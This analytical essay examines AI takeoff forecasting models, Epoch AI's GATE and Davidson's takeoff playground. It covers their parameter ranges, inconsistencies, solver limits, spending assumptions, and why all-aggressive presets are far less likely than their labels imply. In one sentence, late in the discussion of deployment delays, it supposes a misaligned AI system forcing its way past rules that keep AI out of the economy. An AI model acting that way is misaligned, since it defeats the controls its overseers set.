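The other ranges are mostly rounded judgments too. Epoch AI chose an exponent of 3 to 5 for chips because economists usually assume 2 for ordinary capital and the chip supply chain is harder to expand. For several starting values, it took a central estimate and allowed for error by a fixed factor: four for spending on chips, five for software research and ten for hardware research. The training requirement comes closest to having real percentiles, but Epoch AI doesn't state which percentiles of Cotra's distribution 10^33 and 10^41 represent.

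Epoch AI's range for ρ, which measures how strongly tasks bottleneck one another, runs from −5 to −0.2, whereas the published studies it cites imply values between about −1.2 and −0.15. The lower end is far below those estimates to allow for very strong bottlenecks, and the upper end is slightly below their highest value to keep ρ safely below zero. If AI did unlimited work on half of all tasks, total labour input would rise 64-fold with ρ at −0.2 but only 2.3-fold at −5.

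A bundle built from the ends of these ranges would therefore not be a true 5th or 95th percentile bundle, even if it were labeled as one. Epoch AI may have fitted proper distributions to the parameters when it made the bundles, but it hasn't published any.

### Where the paper and the documentation disagree

Most of the inconsistencies are small. The paper's table gives the FLOP gap fraction as 0.55, but the heading above the explanation gives 0.52. The formula measures the gap from the point where AI can do 20% of tasks, while the text measures it from the first task that AI can't do yet, which by default comes right after the first 10%. In the table of software parameters, the default for λ and the bottom of its range seem to be swapped.

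The disagreement over maximum software efficiency matters more. The top of the range is 10^8 times the efficiency of 2025 in the paper and 10^12 times in the documentation. The starting run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP is nearly 11 orders of magnitude short of the default training requirement for full automation. If a bundle used a ceiling of 10^12, better algorithms could close that gap without any more physical computation in the training run, but a ceiling of 10^8 would be too low even with the maximum help from extra runtime.

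Epoch AI calls its value for this ceiling "highly speculative", and the arguments behind it support very different figures. Comparing the training of a leading image-recognition system with a theoretical minimum leaves room for about 10 OOMs. Comparing Davidson's training requirement with the computation a human brain performs in 30 years leaves room for 12. The last argument is that algorithms have gained about 4 OOMs since 2014 and will more likely than not gain another 4. Epoch AI chose the most cautious figure, 4, as the default.

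The ceiling on software efficiency affects a run long before software reaches it, because GATE scales the rate of progress by the fraction of the distance to the ceiling that remains, measured in orders of magnitude. When software is 100 times as efficient as in 2025, a ceiling of 10^4 cuts the rate of progress by half, while a ceiling of 10^12 cuts it by a sixth.

The two versions also imply different research returns. For software, the documentation gives 1.25, while the paper's defaults (λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.32) give a λ/φ ratio of 0.44. For hardware, the documentation gives 5.2, and the paper's defaults give 1.8.

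Both differences come from one conversion. Epoch AI started with a λ of 0.4, taken from a study of human researchers improving the chess program Stockfish, and calculated φ so that the returns would match the published estimates. It then multiplied λ by 0.35, because GATE counts dollars instead of researchers and extra money partly goes into higher prices. In the paper, Epoch AI left φ unchanged, so the returns fell by the same factor.

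The two figures for software are on opposite sides of 1, the dividing line between accelerating and slowing progress. The simulator probably used the documentation's figure, since the documentation lists research returns as a separate setting. But a user who copied the paper's defaults would get much weaker feedback from software research.

### When the calculation fails

Epoch AI warns that GATE's results are conditional on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch AI's own forecasts. It considers GATE most useful for the broad pattern of AI automation and the exact figures much less reliable. It also warns that some of the output may be wrong even on the model's own assumptions, because the computer sometimes fails to find the best plan.

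The *GATE* paper identifies ρ, η and the FLOP gap as parameters that need particular care. Extreme values of ρ can make the calculation unstable, and unsuitable values of η can leave the solver's search with no clear direction for improvement. If the FLOP gap is too small, automation happens in jumps that the solver handles badly. Users typically get an error message if they set values outside the recommended ranges. Greenblatt reports that one of his runs never finished.

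The recommended ranges are therefore partly meant to keep the simulator reliable, which is another reason not to read them as percentiles. They also limit which scenarios the bundles could include. GATE can't reliably simulate AI going from automating a few tasks to automating all of them within a single order of magnitude of compute, however probable that may be.

Epoch AI built two checks into the solver. The first solves the problem again with a much simpler plan that has one set of decisions for each phase of automation. If the simple plan gives the household a better outcome than the detailed one, the search has gone wrong. The second replaces the household's utility function at very high levels of consumption and tests whether the solution still holds. Epoch AI's older documentation recommends checking odd results by changing the settings slightly and looking for a large change in the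 output. This is useful for preset sweeps because an outer bundle changes several of the sensitive parameters at once.

Even when GATE is solved correctly, its results are doubtful at the start and end of a run. In the first years, the planner's investments can be very different from firms' actual investments. After full automation, all AI training in the model stops because no tasks are left to learn, although in reality AI might go on to do things that people can't.

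A sensitivity analysis would show how much the results depend on each setting. Epoch AI's documentation still lists one as future work, and in its March 2025 launch post for *GATE*, Epoch AI promised a detailed follow-up paper "in the near future". Three months later, Potlogea and Ho (2025) discussed in *AI and explosive growth redux* how growth in GATE responds to stronger bottlenecks and to the optional add-ons, but they did not test the parameters systematically. Epoch AI does not seem to have published a systematic test since. The list of the four most important parameters still rests on the team's experience with GATE, whereas Davidson tested each of his parameters separately.

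### The default against actual spending

According to the launch post, GATE's default values put 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion, into AI in the first year, which the post calls unrealistic. Potlogea and Ho give $25 trillion for 2025, or 24% of world output.

Actual spending is far lower. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. That is under 1% of GATE's $110 trillion figure for world output in 2024. Not all of this money goes to AI, and other firms and countries also invest, but even twice that amount would be less than a tenth of what GATE's planner spends.

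GATE starts from actual 2024 spending on AI chips and data centres, which was about $200 billion. The four firms' plans amount to less than a fourfold increase on that in two years, while the planner's first-year investment is more than a hundredfold increase.

The planner spends so much because the potential return is so large. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do every task might capture much of that value. If reaching full automation a year earlier is worth tens of trillions of dollars, it can make sense to spend trillions to do so. The planner also has no competitors, no difficulty raising money and, by default, no doubt that the investment will pay off.

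GATE calculates the optimal level of investment, so low actual spending doesn't directly refute it. Potlogea and Ho take the discrepancy as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI. They also list other explanations, including fear of future regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and the possibility that investors see flaws in GATE's assumptions. They don't know which matters most. Turning on two of the optional add-ons only reduces the first-year share from 24% to about 15%.

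Whatever the explanation, the gap is too large for the default run to be a reliable timetable. More spending buys more effective compute, so every later step happens earlier. With default values, GATE projects that world output will grow by 23% in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho already considered this extremely unlikely in 2025, and 2027 is now less than three months away.

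A different bundle would probably not have solved the problem with early investment. Making the household less patient or raising the cost of adding chips quickly should reduce early investment, but GATE has no setting that ties spending in the first year to what firms spent the year before. Davidson's model handles early investment better because investment grows from its actual level.

### The default against software progress

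GATE's default growth rate for software efficiency looks too slow. It starts at 70% a year, which Epoch AI derives from a doubling time of about 16 months. Epoch AI's later trend shows efficiency tripling each year, so it doubles in less than eight months, slightly faster than the fast end of GATE's range.

When Epoch AI set the default, it cited studies with similar estimates, which found doubling times of 16 and 9 months for image recognition and 8 months for language models. It chose the slow end because it thinks progress toward AI that can do all tasks is slower than progress on particular benchmarks.

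A benchmark study typically fixes a level of performance and measures how much less computation a newer algorithm needs to reach it, whereas GATE's software efficiency also has to cover progress that lets AI perform new tasks. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can greatly improve the benchmark figure without bringing full automation much closer.

The measured rate also depends on the size of the model. The GATE paper gives the example of an innovation that halves the computation needed for a very small model but reduces it tenfold for a very large one. An estimate from small models could therefore be too low for the largest training runs.

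Epoch AI was probably right to expect slower progress across all tasks than on benchmarks, but how much slower is a guess. Nothing in its documentation supports 70% over, say, 120%. It is also unclear what the 70% means in the simulator. Efficiency that doubles every 16 months grows 68% a year with annual compounding, but GATE's equation uses a continuous growth rate. If the 70% is a continuous rate, efficiency doubles every 12 months, which would close part of the gap to the benchmark estimates.

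The planner's enormous budget doesn't make up for a low starting rate, because with a λ of 0.14, spending ten times as much on software research raises the rate of progress by only 38%.

The ceiling on software efficiency may affect the date of full automation more than the starting rate of improvement does. Ignoring the slowdown on the way, software would reach the default ceiling of 10^4 in about 17 years at 70% a year, compounded annually, and in a little over eight years at a threefold improvement a year. In both cases software contributes 4 of the nearly 11 orders of magnitude between the starting run and the training requirement, and the rest has to come from chips, spending and extra runtime. A bundle that raised only the rate of software progress would deliver the same 4 orders of magnitude sooner. Also raising the ceiling to 10^12 would let software cover the whole distance.

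## How likely is a future in which every parameter is aggressive?

If a preset sets every parameter to its 5th percentile, the future it describes is usually far less likely than one in twenty, because many unlikely things have to be true at once. How much less likely depends mostly on whether the parameters tend to move together.

### Many unlikely values at once

The simplest model that shows the effect adds n independent, equally weighted inputs to get an output. Each input follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The output represents the date of full automation, so low values are aggressive. The 5th percentile of each input is 1.645 standard deviations below its mean, or z = −1.645.

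With every input at that value, the output is −1.645n. But the standard deviation of the output is only √n, because in most draws some inputs are high and others low, and they partly cancel out. In units of its own standard deviation, the output is therefore at

z = −1.645n / √n = −1.645√n

With four inputs, the output is 3.29 standard deviations below its mean, and the chance of an output at least that low is about 1 in 2,000. With ten inputs, it is 5.2 standard deviations below, and the chance is about 1 in 10 million.

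These figures count every combination of inputs that gives such a low output. The chance that every input falls below its own 5th percentile is even smaller, at 0.05^4 (1 in 160,000) for four inputs and about 1 in 10 trillion for ten. The larger figures are a fairer test of a preset, because someone preparing for full automation by 2027 cares about the date, not which input values lead to it.

Conversely, for the output to reach its own 5th percentile, each input has to be only 1.645/√n standard deviations below its median. That is near the 21st percentile for each of four inputs and near the 30th for each of ten. A one-in-twenty preset with ten parameters would therefore set each one only slightly faster than its median.

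| Number of equal inputs | Chance of an output as low as the preset's, independent inputs | Same, with correlation of 0.5 between inputs | Where each independent input must sit for a 5th-percentile output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5th percentile |
| 4 | 1 in 2,000 | 1.9% | 21st percentile |
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 1.3% | 30th percentile |

A sum is a reasonable stand-in for a takeoff model because effective compute is a product, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Feedback makes the real models much more explosive, but that alone doesn't make the preset any more likely, because percentiles depend only on rank order. If a lower sum always means an earlier date, the run with the lowest sum out of 2,000 also has the earliest date, however strong the feedback is.

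Unequal weights are more realistic. If the weights are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the preset's output is −1.645 × 6, and the output's standard deviation is √(9 + 1 + 1 + 1), or about 3.46. That puts the preset at z = −2.85. The chance of an output at least that extreme is about 0.2%, or 1 in 450, which is still far below one in twenty. The heavy input accounts for three quarters of the variance, so the other inputs are less likely to offset it. Davidson's model probably looks somewhat like this, since he found that the training requirement matters most.

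Correlation matters more. If every pair of inputs has a correlation of ρ, the output is at

z = −1.645 · √(n / (1 + (n−1)ρ))

If the inputs have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, setting four of them to their 5th percentiles gives an output with about a 1.9% chance of being matched or exceeded in aggressiveness. With ten inputs the chance is 1.3%, and adding more never takes it below 1%. For the output to be at its 5th percentile, each input has to be at about its 10th or 11th. A preset of 5th-percentile values describes a 5th-percentile future only if all the inputs are perfectly correlated. So anyone who treats the aggressive preset as a realistic possibility has to believe that aggressive values tend to occur together.

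### Do aggressive values come as a package?

Some parameters tend to be aggressive together. In Davidson's model, a low training requirement rules out a wide FLOP gap, which links two of the most important parameters. The link is weaker at the conservative end, because a high requirement allows a wide gap but doesn't force one. Spending parameters probably move together as well, since the commercial success that leads investors to buy more chips also pays for more research. Davidson linked hardware and software spending in his random draws.

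With other parameters, a more aggressive value for one implies a less aggressive value for another. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson explains that past data fix only the product of research returns and the parallelisation penalty, not each value separately. In image recognition, algorithmic efficiency doubled 2.5 times for each doubling of research input. This implies returns of 2.5 if parallel research loses nothing (a penalty of 1), but about 3.6 if the penalty is 0.7.

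A preset that combined returns of 3.6 with a penalty of 1 would make software improve over 40% faster than it did in the data, for the same growth in research, so the combination isn't defensible even though each value is on its own. This kind of negative correlation makes an all-aggressive preset even less likely than it would be if the inputs were independent. When two independent inputs are both set to their 5th percentiles, an output that extreme has a 1% chance, but with a correlation of −0.5 between them the chance falls to 1 in 2,000.

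A forecaster's errors can also be correlated even when the parameters are not. One person usually chooses all the ranges, so a habit of caution would affect every one of them. Davidson deliberately chose a low figure for software progress, and effective compute has since grown much faster than his original settings implied. If both reflect a general tendency to underestimate the pace, his other central values are probably too slow as well. That is a good reason to take the aggressive preset more seriously than one would if the parameters were treated as independent, and also a reason to make the central preset faster.

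### Where the playground's presets sit

In Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis, the aggressive and conservative values are the limits of the random draws for nearly every parameter, so they are more extreme than 5th or 95th percentiles.

For returns to software research, for example, Davidson's central value is 1.25, and his bounds are 0.8 and 5. Under his sampling rule, a quarter of the draws fall below 1 and another quarter above 2.5. The 95th percentile is about 4.4, so even unusually high draws will usually be below the upper bound. Davidson got his central value by halving the image-recognition figure of 2.5 out of caution.

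An all-aggressive run needs every parameter at such a limit. If the model's sixteen main parameters all varied independently, the chance that every one fell on the aggressive side of its central value would be 1 in 65,536. The odds against getting at least one such run in 10,000 would be about six to one. The links that Davidson built into the draws make such a run more likely, but the preset's values are much further from the central values than this calculation requires.

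The Aggressive preset lies at the edge of the distribution or beyond it. If each aggressive value does shorten takeoff, a random run should have a shorter takeoff than the preset only when it draws a lower training requirement. The Conservative preset lies at the opposite edge for the same reason.

The published results are consistent with this picture, but they are too sparse to test it closely. With the parallelisation penalty at 0.7, the Aggressive preset gives full automation in 2027, sixteen years before the median of the main Monte Carlo analysis. Epoch AI also calls its second Monte Carlo analysis "aggressive", but only because it assumes a lower training requirement, and just 28% of its runs reached full automation before 2030.

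The Best Guess preset's date of 2044 is close to the median of 2043, but its takeoff of about five years is longer than most. The takeoff falls at roughly the 68th percentile, interpolating on a logarithmic scale between the median and the 90th percentile.

Lopsided ranges may be part of the reason. The upper bound for software returns is four times the central value of 1.25, while the lower bound is only about a third below it, so the average draw on a logarithmic scale is about 1.6. When many inputs combine, the median result tends to follow the inputs' averages rather than their medians. If other ranges are skewed in the same direction, a preset built from median values will be slower than the median run.

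### Social Security's two ranges

The trustees of the US Social Security system, which pays pensions and disability benefits, have published both kinds of range side by side since 2003. Their three fixed projections work much like presets. The intermediate alternative uses middle values, the high-cost alternative uses values that raise the cost of benefits relative to taxable wages, and the low-cost alternative uses values that lower it. An appendix to the Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) compares these projections with 5,000 random simulations.

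In the simulations, birth rates, mortality, immigration, inflation, wages, unemployment and several other variables each fluctuate from year to year. Some raise costs while others lower them, so the range of simulated costs tends to be narrower than the range between the low-cost and high-cost alternatives. The trustees give this as one of the fundamental differences between the two methods.

The middles of the two ranges are nearly identical. The reserves run out in 2034 in both the intermediate alternative and the median simulation, and between 2032 and 2039 in 95% of the simulations. The median long-range shortfall is 4.38% of taxable wages, compared with 4.42% in the intermediate alternative. The results agree partly because the trustees built each equation to follow the intermediate values when there is no random variation.

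On four of the six measures the trustees compare, including the year the reserves run out and the long-range shortfall, the 95% range from the simulations falls inside the range between the low-cost and high-cost alternatives. On these measures, a result at least as extreme as a given alternative therefore has at most about a 1 in 40 chance in the simulations. On the other two, the total unfunded obligation and the cost in the 75th year as a share of GDP, at least one end of the simulated range falls outside the range between the alternatives.

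Interest rates show how an outer preset can be both improbable and too mild. The trustees assume low interest rates in the high-cost alternative and high ones in the low-cost alternative. The Social Security Administration tracks how much the funds would have to borrow to keep paying full benefits after the reserves run out. Low interest rates keep that debt down, so the high-cost alternative looks better on this measure than its costs alone would suggest. In the simulations, interest rates are almost unrelated to costs, so some runs combine high costs with high interest rates, which neither outer alternative does.

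High and low values also cancel over time, which narrows the range. The trustees' chart has a line for the 97.5th percentile of cost in each year, but no single simulation follows it. A simulation near the line in one year may be far from it in another, so the chance that costs average that much over the whole period is well below 2.5%. Similarly, a takeoff preset that holds spending growth at its highest rate every year is much less likely than a single year at that rate, unless whatever made growth fast in the first year lasts.

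Even so, the trustees don't consider the simulations better than the fixed alternatives. They warn that the equations reflect only the historical period, that many experts expect larger shifts, and that the true uncertainty may exceed the simulated range. In 2021 they added random variation in the long-run average of each variable, because fluctuations around a fixed average leave out the possibility that the average itself is wrong. The warning applies more strongly to AI, because there is much less history to estimate from.

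### Half a child in every country

The United Nations changes only fertility in its high and low population variants, and it does so everywhere at once. Mortality and migration stay as they are in the medium projection. According to the methodology report for *World Population Prospects 2024*, fertility in the high variant is above the medium projection by 0.25 births per woman in 2024–2028, 0.4 in the next five years and 0.5 from 2034 on. The low variant subtracts the same amounts.

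Fertility in one country may quite plausibly differ from the projection by half a child per woman, but it is less plausible that all 237 countries and areas would differ in the same direction for most of a century. Suppose a shift of half a child has a 10% chance in each country, and there are many countries of equal size. The chance that average fertility shifts that far is about 0.2% if the correlation between any two countries is 0.2, and about 8% if it is 0.8. The likelihood of the low variant therefore depends on this correlation, which the variant doesn't specify.

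The UN's probabilistic population projections account for correlation between countries. For each country, the UN calculates 2,000 population paths from random draws of fertility, life expectancy and migration. It links fertility in two countries more closely if they share a border, lie in the same region or had the same colonial ruler after 1945. It then adds up the countries' populations within each of the 2,000 paths and takes percentiles of the totals. Adding up every country's 5th percentile instead would repeat the mistake of the all-aggressive preset, which combines extreme values as if they always occurred together.

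The United Nations (2024) expected the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to about 10.2 billion by 2100. Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) still gave that peak as the UN forecast in July 2026. The probabilistic method also gives the chance of a peak within this century, which a set of variants could not. ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* reported that chance as 80%.

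The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) notes that that chance had been around 30% a decade earlier. Population forecasters have far better data than AI forecasters, yet their estimate rose from 30% to 80% in ten years. This is a reason not to trust any calculated probability too much, including the very small ones in the table above. A figure like 1 in 10 million measures how surprising an outcome would be if the ranges and correlations were right, and the chance that they are wrong is much greater than 1 in 10 million.

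### Are the outer presets only bounds?

One defence of the outer presets is that they are bounds for a stress test and were never meant to be percentiles. A stress test checks whether a plan would still work under harsh conditions. This defence has some support, since Davidson attached no probabilities to his outer presets and *GATE* presents its simulator as a way of scoping possible trajectories.

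Bounds have an advantage over percentiles because they don't depend on how the parameters are correlated. If the result only rises or only falls as each parameter increases, the Aggressive and Conservative runs enclose every other run within the chosen ranges. Suppose a government's plan needs three years between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. If takeoff lasted more than three years even under the Aggressive preset, the plan would have enough time under any combination of values in the ranges, and nobody would need to estimate probabilities to show this.

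That guarantee fails when a parameter helps on one measure and hurts on another. A narrower FLOP gap shortens takeoff but delays full automation, just as low interest rates make Social Security's high-cost alternative less severe. The playground's Aggressive preset is set for fast takeoff, so it need not give the earliest possible date for full automation. The bounds are also only as reliable as the parameter ranges used to set them, and the training requirement, the most important parameter, has no hard limits in Davidson's random draws.

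A stress test can't establish how much to spend on preparing for a scenario, because that depends on how likely the scenario is. Preparing for a two-year takeoff might mean building institutions long before they are needed, at considerable cost. That could well be worth it if the scenario has a 2% chance of happening, and a waste of money if the chance is 1 in 10 million. The same aggressive preset could have either probability, depending on how many parameters matter and how strongly they are linked.

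The defence works better for Davidson's presets than for GATE's. Davidson's labels, "aggressive" and "conservative", are vague enough to describe bounds, but GATE's bundle of 95th percentile values may lead users to read its output as a 95th percentile too. The distance between two such bundles would also be a poor error bar. With four independent inputs of equal weight, the range from all 5th percentiles to all 95th percentiles is twice as wide as the output's true 90% range. With ten it is more than three times as wide, though if those ten inputs had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, it would be only about a third wider than the true range.

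## Do the presets describe different futures or one future at different speeds?

With the same parallelisation penalty, the playground gives full automation in 2027 under Aggressive and in 2040 under Best Guess. Those dates could belong to two different futures or to one future at two speeds. The two runs describe the same future if stretching the time axis of one reproduces the other for all tracked variables at once.

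Suppose that in one run world output has doubled by the time AI can do half of all tasks, and has grown tenfold by the time AI can do all of them. In a second run everything takes three times as long, but output is the same as in the first run at each level of automation. The second run describes the same future at a third of the speed. In a third run, output hardly grows until AI can do nearly everything, and then it rises sharply. The third run describes a different future, because no change of time scale can match both its automation curve and its output curve to those of the first run.

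Comparing automation curves alone can't show that two presets describe different futures if the time axis can be stretched by different amounts at different points. If the share of tasks AI can do climbs without pause from 10% to 100% in two runs, each run reaches every level in between on exactly one date. Matching those dates gives a stretch that makes the curves coincide. Showing a difference therefore takes at least two variables, because the stretch that aligns the first must also align the second. The easiest way to check is to drop the time axis and plot one variable against the other, such as output against automation. If the runs trace the same line, they describe the same future.

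A stricter version of the test allows only one stretching factor for the whole run. A single curve can fail this version, because a curve that speeds up partway still speeds up after a uniform stretch. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a measure that works this way, the ratio between successive doubling times of world output, which Davidson takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. They would be the same if every doubling took half as long. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more a fast takeoff and ratios of 2 or less a slow one, and by his figures the doublings since 1913 all had ratios below 2. He mostly reports takeoff in years instead, because years are easier to think about, but a shorter takeoff in years could reflect either a differently shaped curve or the same curve run faster.

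### A toy case

GATE's definitions are simple enough to try the test by hand. The largest training run at the start is 10^25.7 FLOP and the default training requirement is 10^36.5, a distance of 10.8 OOMs. The default gap fraction of 0.55 puts the 20% line 45% of the way along. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, then

years to 20% automation = (1 − gap fraction) × distance / growth

years to 100% automation = distance / growth

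| Setting changed | Years to 20% | Years to 100% | Takeoff in years | Share of the run before the 20% line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (growth of 1 OOM a year) | 4.9 | 10.8 | 5.9 | 45% |
| Growth of 2 OOMs a year | 2.4 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 45% |
| Requirement of 10^33 FLOP | 3.3 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 45% |
| Gap fraction of 0.8 | 2.2 | 10.8 | 8.6 | 20% |

Doubling the growth rate halves the time to both 20% and full automation. Cutting the requirement to 10^33 shortens both times by about a third, so it also only rescales the path of automation. Raising the gap fraction brings 20% automation forward by almost three years but doesn't change the date of full automation. In that run, people live with useful but incomplete AI for most of the period, which uniformly speeding up or slowing down the default run can't reproduce.

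Forecasters argue a great deal about the training requirement and the growth of compute. In the toy case, both affect just the pace, because they enter the two formulas only through distance divided by growth. The gap fraction is the only input that changes the proportions.

The low-requirement run in the third row passes the test if one measures effective compute as a share of the distance covered, but fails if one measures it in FLOP. This is because AI can do everything when the largest training run is about 3,000 times smaller than in the default run. If the compute for running AI grows in step with the compute for training it, there are also about 3,000 times fewer AI workers at that point. Machine labour might then be scarce and expensive for a while, unlike in the default run.

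In Davidson's model, the gap between 20% and full automation is a fixed number of OOMs, so changing only the requirement for full automation would change the proportions, but his two extra runs changed both the requirement and the gap. Starting from a largest run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the 20% line lies 65% of the way to full automation with his central values, 65% with a requirement of 10^33 and a gap of 3 OOMs, and 59% with 10^39 and 6 OOMs. By the toy calculation, the low-requirement run is almost exactly the central case at a higher speed.

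The toy case leaves out the full models' feedback from automation to growth, the planner who chooses investment, the rising cost of adding chips quickly and the limits on efficiency. It also starts the gap at 20% automation, as GATE's formula for the automated fraction does. In the equation that GATE actually solves, the automated share starts rising from 10% at that point, so it would reach 20% about eight months later in the default case.

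Another omission is the option of trading runtime compute for training compute, which in GATE amounts to a head start of up to 2.5 orders of magnitude. With that head start, the default run reaches the 20% line after 2.4 years and ends after 8.3, while the run with the lower training requirement reaches it after 0.8 years and ends after 4.8. The 20% line now comes 28% of the way through the default run and 16% of the way through the other. Even the training requirement now affects the shape a little, because a fixed head start covers a larger share of a smaller requirement.

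### What counts as aggressive

A small FLOP gap makes takeoff start later but go faster, so it is unclear which value counts as aggressive. The gap may also change the date of full automation, depending on how much partly capable AI speeds up progress. To include this speedup crudely in the toy case, suppose effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, and by 2 OOMs a year after that.

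| Gap fraction | Years to 20% | Years to 100% | Takeoff in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.55 | 4.9 | 7.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.5 | 4.3 |

The smallest gap gives the shortest takeoff but the latest dates, so the choice of value for the aggressive preset depends on the worry. It would be 0.4 for someone worried about an abrupt transition and 0.8 for someone worried about an early one.

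Davidson found the same trade-off in experiments with his full model. For a fixed training requirement, making takeoff two years shorter delayed full automation by about three years. In the toy case, that delay implies that effective compute grows about two and a half times as fast during takeoff as before it. This is close to the ratio in his central run, where effective compute grows by about 0.4 OOMs a year at first and then crosses a gap of 4 OOMs in four to five years.

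A reviewer of Davidson's draft repeatedly encountered this problem. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* recommends warning readers about it wherever it comes up, including in any comparison of "more aggressive" and "less aggressive" scenarios. The training requirement can mislead in a similar way, because a higher value looks conservative but can bring forward wake-up, when investment surges, in Davidson's model. This is probably because a wider gap also shifts the earliest stages of automation toward smaller training runs.

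For GATE, the ambiguity could even reverse the order of two bundles. If compute grows by 1 OOM a year, a fast bundle with a requirement of 10^33 and a gap fraction of 0.4 would cross the 20% line after 4.4 years and finish after 7.3. A slow bundle with 10^41 and 0.8 would finish after 15.3 years but cross the line after 3.1, so it would disrupt the economy first. Slower compute growth in the slow bundle could restore the expected order, but the 20% line would still come 60% of the way through the fast run and 20% of the way through the slow one.

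### Where the full models change the shape

Research returns can turn a steady curve into one that accelerates or fades. Epoch AI's range for software runs from 0.5 to 3, on both sides of the dividing line at 1. To see what that does, suppose AI carries out software research on a fixed stock of chips, so that research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency. In GATE's equation, efficiency E then grows at a rate proportional to E^(λ−φ), leaving aside the ceiling. With λ at 0.4, the figure for research labour, and with software already a thousand times better than at the start, the next doubling takes:

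- about a sixth as long as the first one did, if returns are 3
- a little over half as long, if returns are 1.25
- 16 times as long, if returns are 0.5

Stretching time by a constant factor would not turn one of these runs into another. An uneven stretch would align the software curves but misalign the hardware curves, because new chip factories take about two years to build regardless of progress in algorithms. With high returns, software therefore improves much faster than hardware, while with low returns most later progress has to come from more and better chips.

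Limits on efficiency can stop software progress altogether. With an underlying growth rate of 70% a year, compounded annually, and GATE's default ceiling of 10^4, software becomes 100 times better after 12 years but takes 24 years to become 1,000 times better, because progress slows near the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 instead, software never gets past a hundredfold improvement, so stretching the time axis can't make even this single curve match the first one. Reaching full automation would then take up to 100 times as much physical computation as in the first run, with the additional chips, power and money that requires.

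How much automation raises output depends on the strength of bottlenecks. At GATE's default ρ of −0.65, total labour input can rise at most about sixfold when AI can do half of all tasks, but this limit is far higher at one end of the range for ρ and far lower at the other. Two runs could therefore have the same automation dates and still produce very different economies. Weak bottlenecks allow a boom well before AI can do everything, while strong ones delay most of the gain until the last tasks are automated.

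GATE also has an optional setting in which displaced workers leave the labour force for good. By default, they move at once to tasks that AI can't do yet. The optional setting lowers the sixfold limit to about threefold. It might barely change the dates at which AI becomes able to do particular tasks, but far more people would be out of work. *GATE* states that the model does not calculate wages, so its results lack one of the variables that would best distinguish these two futures.

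Some rates stay fixed even when the takeoff is faster. Chips in GATE wear out at 30% a year, and the paper gives no range for that figure. About 95% of the chips in use at the start would be gone by the end of a ten-year takeoff, while about three quarters would still be running at the end of a one-year takeoff. Since better designs only improve new chips, a one-year takeoff has to rely more on algorithms, and on moving existing chips into training, than a ten-year takeoff does. One run would be an exact slow-motion copy of another only if every rate and delay in the model changed by the same factor, including how fast chips wear out and how patient households are.

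Delays in deploying AI also matter. The *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes the takeoff of capabilities from the takeoff of their effects, and either can be faster. If rules and safety concerns hold back advanced AI and then ease over decades, capabilities can take off quickly while their effects arrive slowly. If the rules instead keep AI out of the economy until a misaligned system forces its way past them, the effects arrive suddenly. No playground preset can produce either outcome, because the model assumes that firms deploy new AI without delay.

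Davidson treated the difficulty of reorganising workplaces as a reason for a smaller FLOP gap. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer objects that a delay and a smaller gap both shorten takeoff but may lead to quite different dynamics. Takeoff duration alone would not show this difference. If software improves faster and faster, a fixed delay before anyone can use each improvement eventually limits how fast progress can become, but a smaller gap does not.

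### What the playground runs show

The Aggressive and Conservative presets change research returns, the gap, and substitutability between tasks, so their runs should differ in more than speed. The published results are barely enough to test this. They give only one date for Aggressive, and rescaling another run's timeline can always match a single date.

Kannegieter finds that the parallelisation penalty matters least under Aggressive and most under Conservative. This doesn't settle the question either, because the same pattern would appear if the presets differed only in speed. Counting from the simulation's start in 2022, Best Guess takes 18 years to reach full automation and Aggressive takes five, so speed alone would shrink a five-year delay under Best Guess to about 1.4 years under Aggressive.

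The date when the Aggressive run crosses the 20% line would help show whether it differs from Best Guess only in speed. Best Guess takes 14 of its 18 years to reach that line. If Aggressive were the same run at 3.6 times the speed, it would cross the line around the end of 2025, a little over a year before full automation. A date far from that would mean that the preset also changes the share of the run spent reaching the line.

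The best evidence that the presets differ in more than speed comes from Astral Codex Ten, which reported that the sudden acceleration in hardware and software progress disappeared under Conservative. Slowing the whole timeline by the same factor can make an acceleration gentler or push it past the end of the chart, but can't remove it. If the acceleration was really gone, Conservative describes a future in which AI never sets off a surge in its own development. But the blogger was reading curves off a screen, and a slow enough version of the same surge might have looked much like no surge.

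### The ending stays the same

*GATE*'s results suggest that slower settings mostly postpone the outcome. According to its launch post, even conservative assumptions, such as modest returns to hardware and software research, give the world enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

A rough calculation shows why this result is hard to avoid. Take the highest training requirement in GATE's range, 10^41 FLOP, and keep the default gap fraction. With the maximum help from extra runtime, AI could then do half of all tasks after a training run of about 10^33.8 FLOP, which is 8.1 OOMs above the starting run. Growing that much in 20 years takes growth of about 2.5 times a year, which is the rate Davidson's model assumes before wake-up and far below the twelvefold growth of recent years. Low ceilings on efficiency could still prevent this, since chips and spending would then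 have to supply much more of the growth, though GATE's planner is unusually willing to fund it.

GATE also assumes that any task becomes automatable once there is enough effective compute. Conservative values can delay the compute or make it more expensive, but they don't introduce tasks that AI can never do. If two runs must both end in full automation, comparing them can't show whether it will happen.

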